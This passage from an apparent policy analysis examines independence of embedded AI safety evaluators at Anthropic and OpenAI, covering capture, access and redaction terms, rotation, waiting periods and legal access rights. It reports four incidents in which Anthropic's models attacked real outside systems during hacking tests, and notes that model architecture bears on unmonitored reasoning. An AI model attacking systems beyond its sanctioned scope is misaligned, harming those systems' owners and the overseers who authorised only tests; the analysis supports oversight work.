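The same closeness makes capture more likely, in which the evaluator comes to serve the company's interests or adopt its point of view. An embedded evaluator learns the company's vocabulary and usually hears its explanation of a problem first. It also has more to lose than an evaluator who gets a week of remote access. Because few other people can see the evidence, few can tell whether the evaluator's judgment has worsened. Continuous assessment would give evaluators the most knowledge, but also the most time to become attached to the people they assess.

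Kalkar and colleagues worry more broadly that if evaluation on developers' terms becomes normal, it will mainly serve developers. They see the growing focus on embedded assessors as an early sign of this. Other businesses and the public also need evaluations of AI systems as people actually use them, which assessors inside a developer's offices can't easily provide.

But an evaluator that stays outside and never sees the monitoring system has to accept the developer's description of it. That is a more serious form of dependence than friendship with the engineers who run the system.

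### How far the companies had got by December

In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, the company announced that METR's team had started work. It also set requirements for evaluators, who shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. The arrangement comes close to what Amodei promised, while OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are more limited:

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's first phase |
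|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed separately with each of four assessors |
| Length | Ongoing, as Amodei promised | Four months for Apollo's team of six |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask for redactions |

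The exclusion of model architecture could matter more than it seems, because architecture affects how much a model can reason without writing anything down. METR's checklist includes an assumption about this, and METR may have to take Anthropic's word for it.

Anthropic also decides whether a passage falls within the agreed categories for redaction, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the content. This helps deter unjustified redactions, but METR may hesitate to criticise a company that provides desks for its staff.

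Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. Reuters describes three tiers of access, with METR in the third. Evaluators in the second tier get less access but can also publish without approval. Those in the first, including SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights afterwards. SecureBio's conclusions could therefore affect whether it gets those rights. An outside body could make that decision instead, or Anthropic could publish the criteria in advance and exclude the review's conclusions from them.

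OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team. Charnock and colleagues note that states must likewise consent to individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets. But a developer could use this power to keep out its sharpest critics. The developer should have to give the evaluator a security or competition reason for each refusal, and the evaluator should be able to publish the number of refusals.

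Apollo has negotiated the right to say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something that employees told Apollo, and to explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. A developer that refuses several times will therefore look evasive.

OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. By early December, Anthropic had largely carried out its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI had carried out part of its promise with four. Neither company had committed to continuing if it later wanted to stop. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could help fund embedded evaluators, secure their access and keep them independent.

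### METR's inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

In September Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to independently investigate all four incidents in which Anthropic's models had attacked real outside systems during hacking tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. The inquiry was useful even before METR published anything, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while assembling material for METR.

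As of its 5 November entry, METR's list of updates includes no report from the inquiry, so the results are still unknown. It is also unclear whether the terms let Anthropic veto the findings. In October Anthropic said that it couldn't veto METR's findings about incidents. But METR's review of misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report came out five days after that announcement, and Anthropic still had a veto over it. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that Anthropic had engaged them before the announcement, and that they expect different terms in future. The agreement on the incidents also dates from before October, so the older terms may apply to it too. METR should state in its report which terms applied.

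METR's July proposal, as summarised by The Decoder, is a good standard for judging the result of Anthropic's inquiry, especially the proposal's questions about safeguards, training and what agents would have done in other circumstances. OpenAI excluded these questions from the Hugging Face investigation, so if Anthropic allows them, its inquiry will be a clear improvement. Anthropic's inquiry also covers four incidents instead of one, which should help METR see whether they share a cause.

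### Testing the remedies

Koivula and Tlaie suggest rotating assessors who work with a single AI company after a set period, as the UK requires for auditors of listed companies. A newcomer has no friends at the company and no earlier conclusions to defend. But rotation loses knowledge that may have taken months to acquire, and it did not prevent false reports in Gujarat, where no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Evaluators can retain more of that knowledge by rotating people gradually. If a team of six replaces two members every six months, each person stays for 18 months and at least four members always have experience. However, the new members still work for an organisation that wants the developer to invite it back.

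A waiting period can make evaluators less likely to go easy on a developer in the hope of a job there. In the US, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised, and senior audit staff face a similar rule. Charnock and colleagues cite these laws in support of a waiting period before evaluators join a *competitor* of the developer. That would protect the developer's secrets, but to reduce capture, the waiting period has to cover the developer itself. A year won't deter somebody who is prepared to wait, and a waiting period may also put off recruits in a field where developers are major employers. The evaluation organization could partly make up for this by paying people while they wait.

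Review by colleagues who stay outside the company takes fewer resources, and it addresses the gradual shift in how evaluators decide close calls. Those colleagues must be able to see the evidence, though. After the March exercise, Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while only some METR staff received a redacted version, so Anthropic could check the evaluator's reasoning more thoroughly than the evaluator's own colleagues could. A contract could name two or three reviewers who may read everything but never work with the company's staff.

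Several evaluators can correct each other's mistakes. Anthropic expects developers to work with more than one at a time, and its deal with Accenture isn't exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Suppose each of two evaluators has a 30% chance of missing a problem. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time. If both rely on the same incomplete archive, the figure could be close to 30%. Evaluators also need to examine the same question to correct each other, and OpenAI's four assessors mostly don't. A developer that picks all its evaluators can also compare them and keep the more lenient ones.

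Having a third party assign the evaluator would prevent this. Licensing is weaker because a developer can still shop around among licensed evaluators. A pilot programme in Connecticut comes closer to assignment, since it lets the state select up to five organisations to assess AI systems. But a third party that only suggests an evaluator has little power if the developer can refuse that evaluator, so assignment probably needs legal backing.

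With a legal right of access, evaluators wouldn't need the developer's invitation. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners over a report it dislikes. From 2028, the Illinois law will guarantee auditors access to the materials they need, although the developer will still choose and pay the auditor. A law that combined guaranteed access, assignment and a central fee would remove most of the financial pressure. Evaluators could still become friends with the developer's staff, and the industry could come to influence the body that assigned them, so colleague review and waiting periods would still be useful.

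One objection to independence rules is that there are too few qualified people already, and every rule that excludes someone with shares, friends or recent employment at a developer leaves fewer. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded assessments to draw staff away from other research and from pre-release testing. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and says that banks get whole teams of resident examiners with rotating staff.

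The shortage of evaluators is a good reason to start with the remedies that use the least expertise. Without hiring anyone, an evaluator can disclose its conflicts, keep a record of close calls and take staff who own shares in a developer off that developer's projects. Rotating whole organisations can wait until there are more of them. The shortage doesn't justify letting the developer choose its evaluator, because a fund or an agency could assign the same few evaluators.

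The shortage may also ease as funding grows. If Anthropic and Accenture invest as much as they expect to, they will together spend an average of at least $400 million a year, far more than METR has raised. Much of the field's growth could therefore come from a firm that Anthropic pays and does business with. Until that changes, Anthropic could use Accenture for large amounts of routine testing and leave the most contested judgments, such as whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, to evaluators it doesn't pay.
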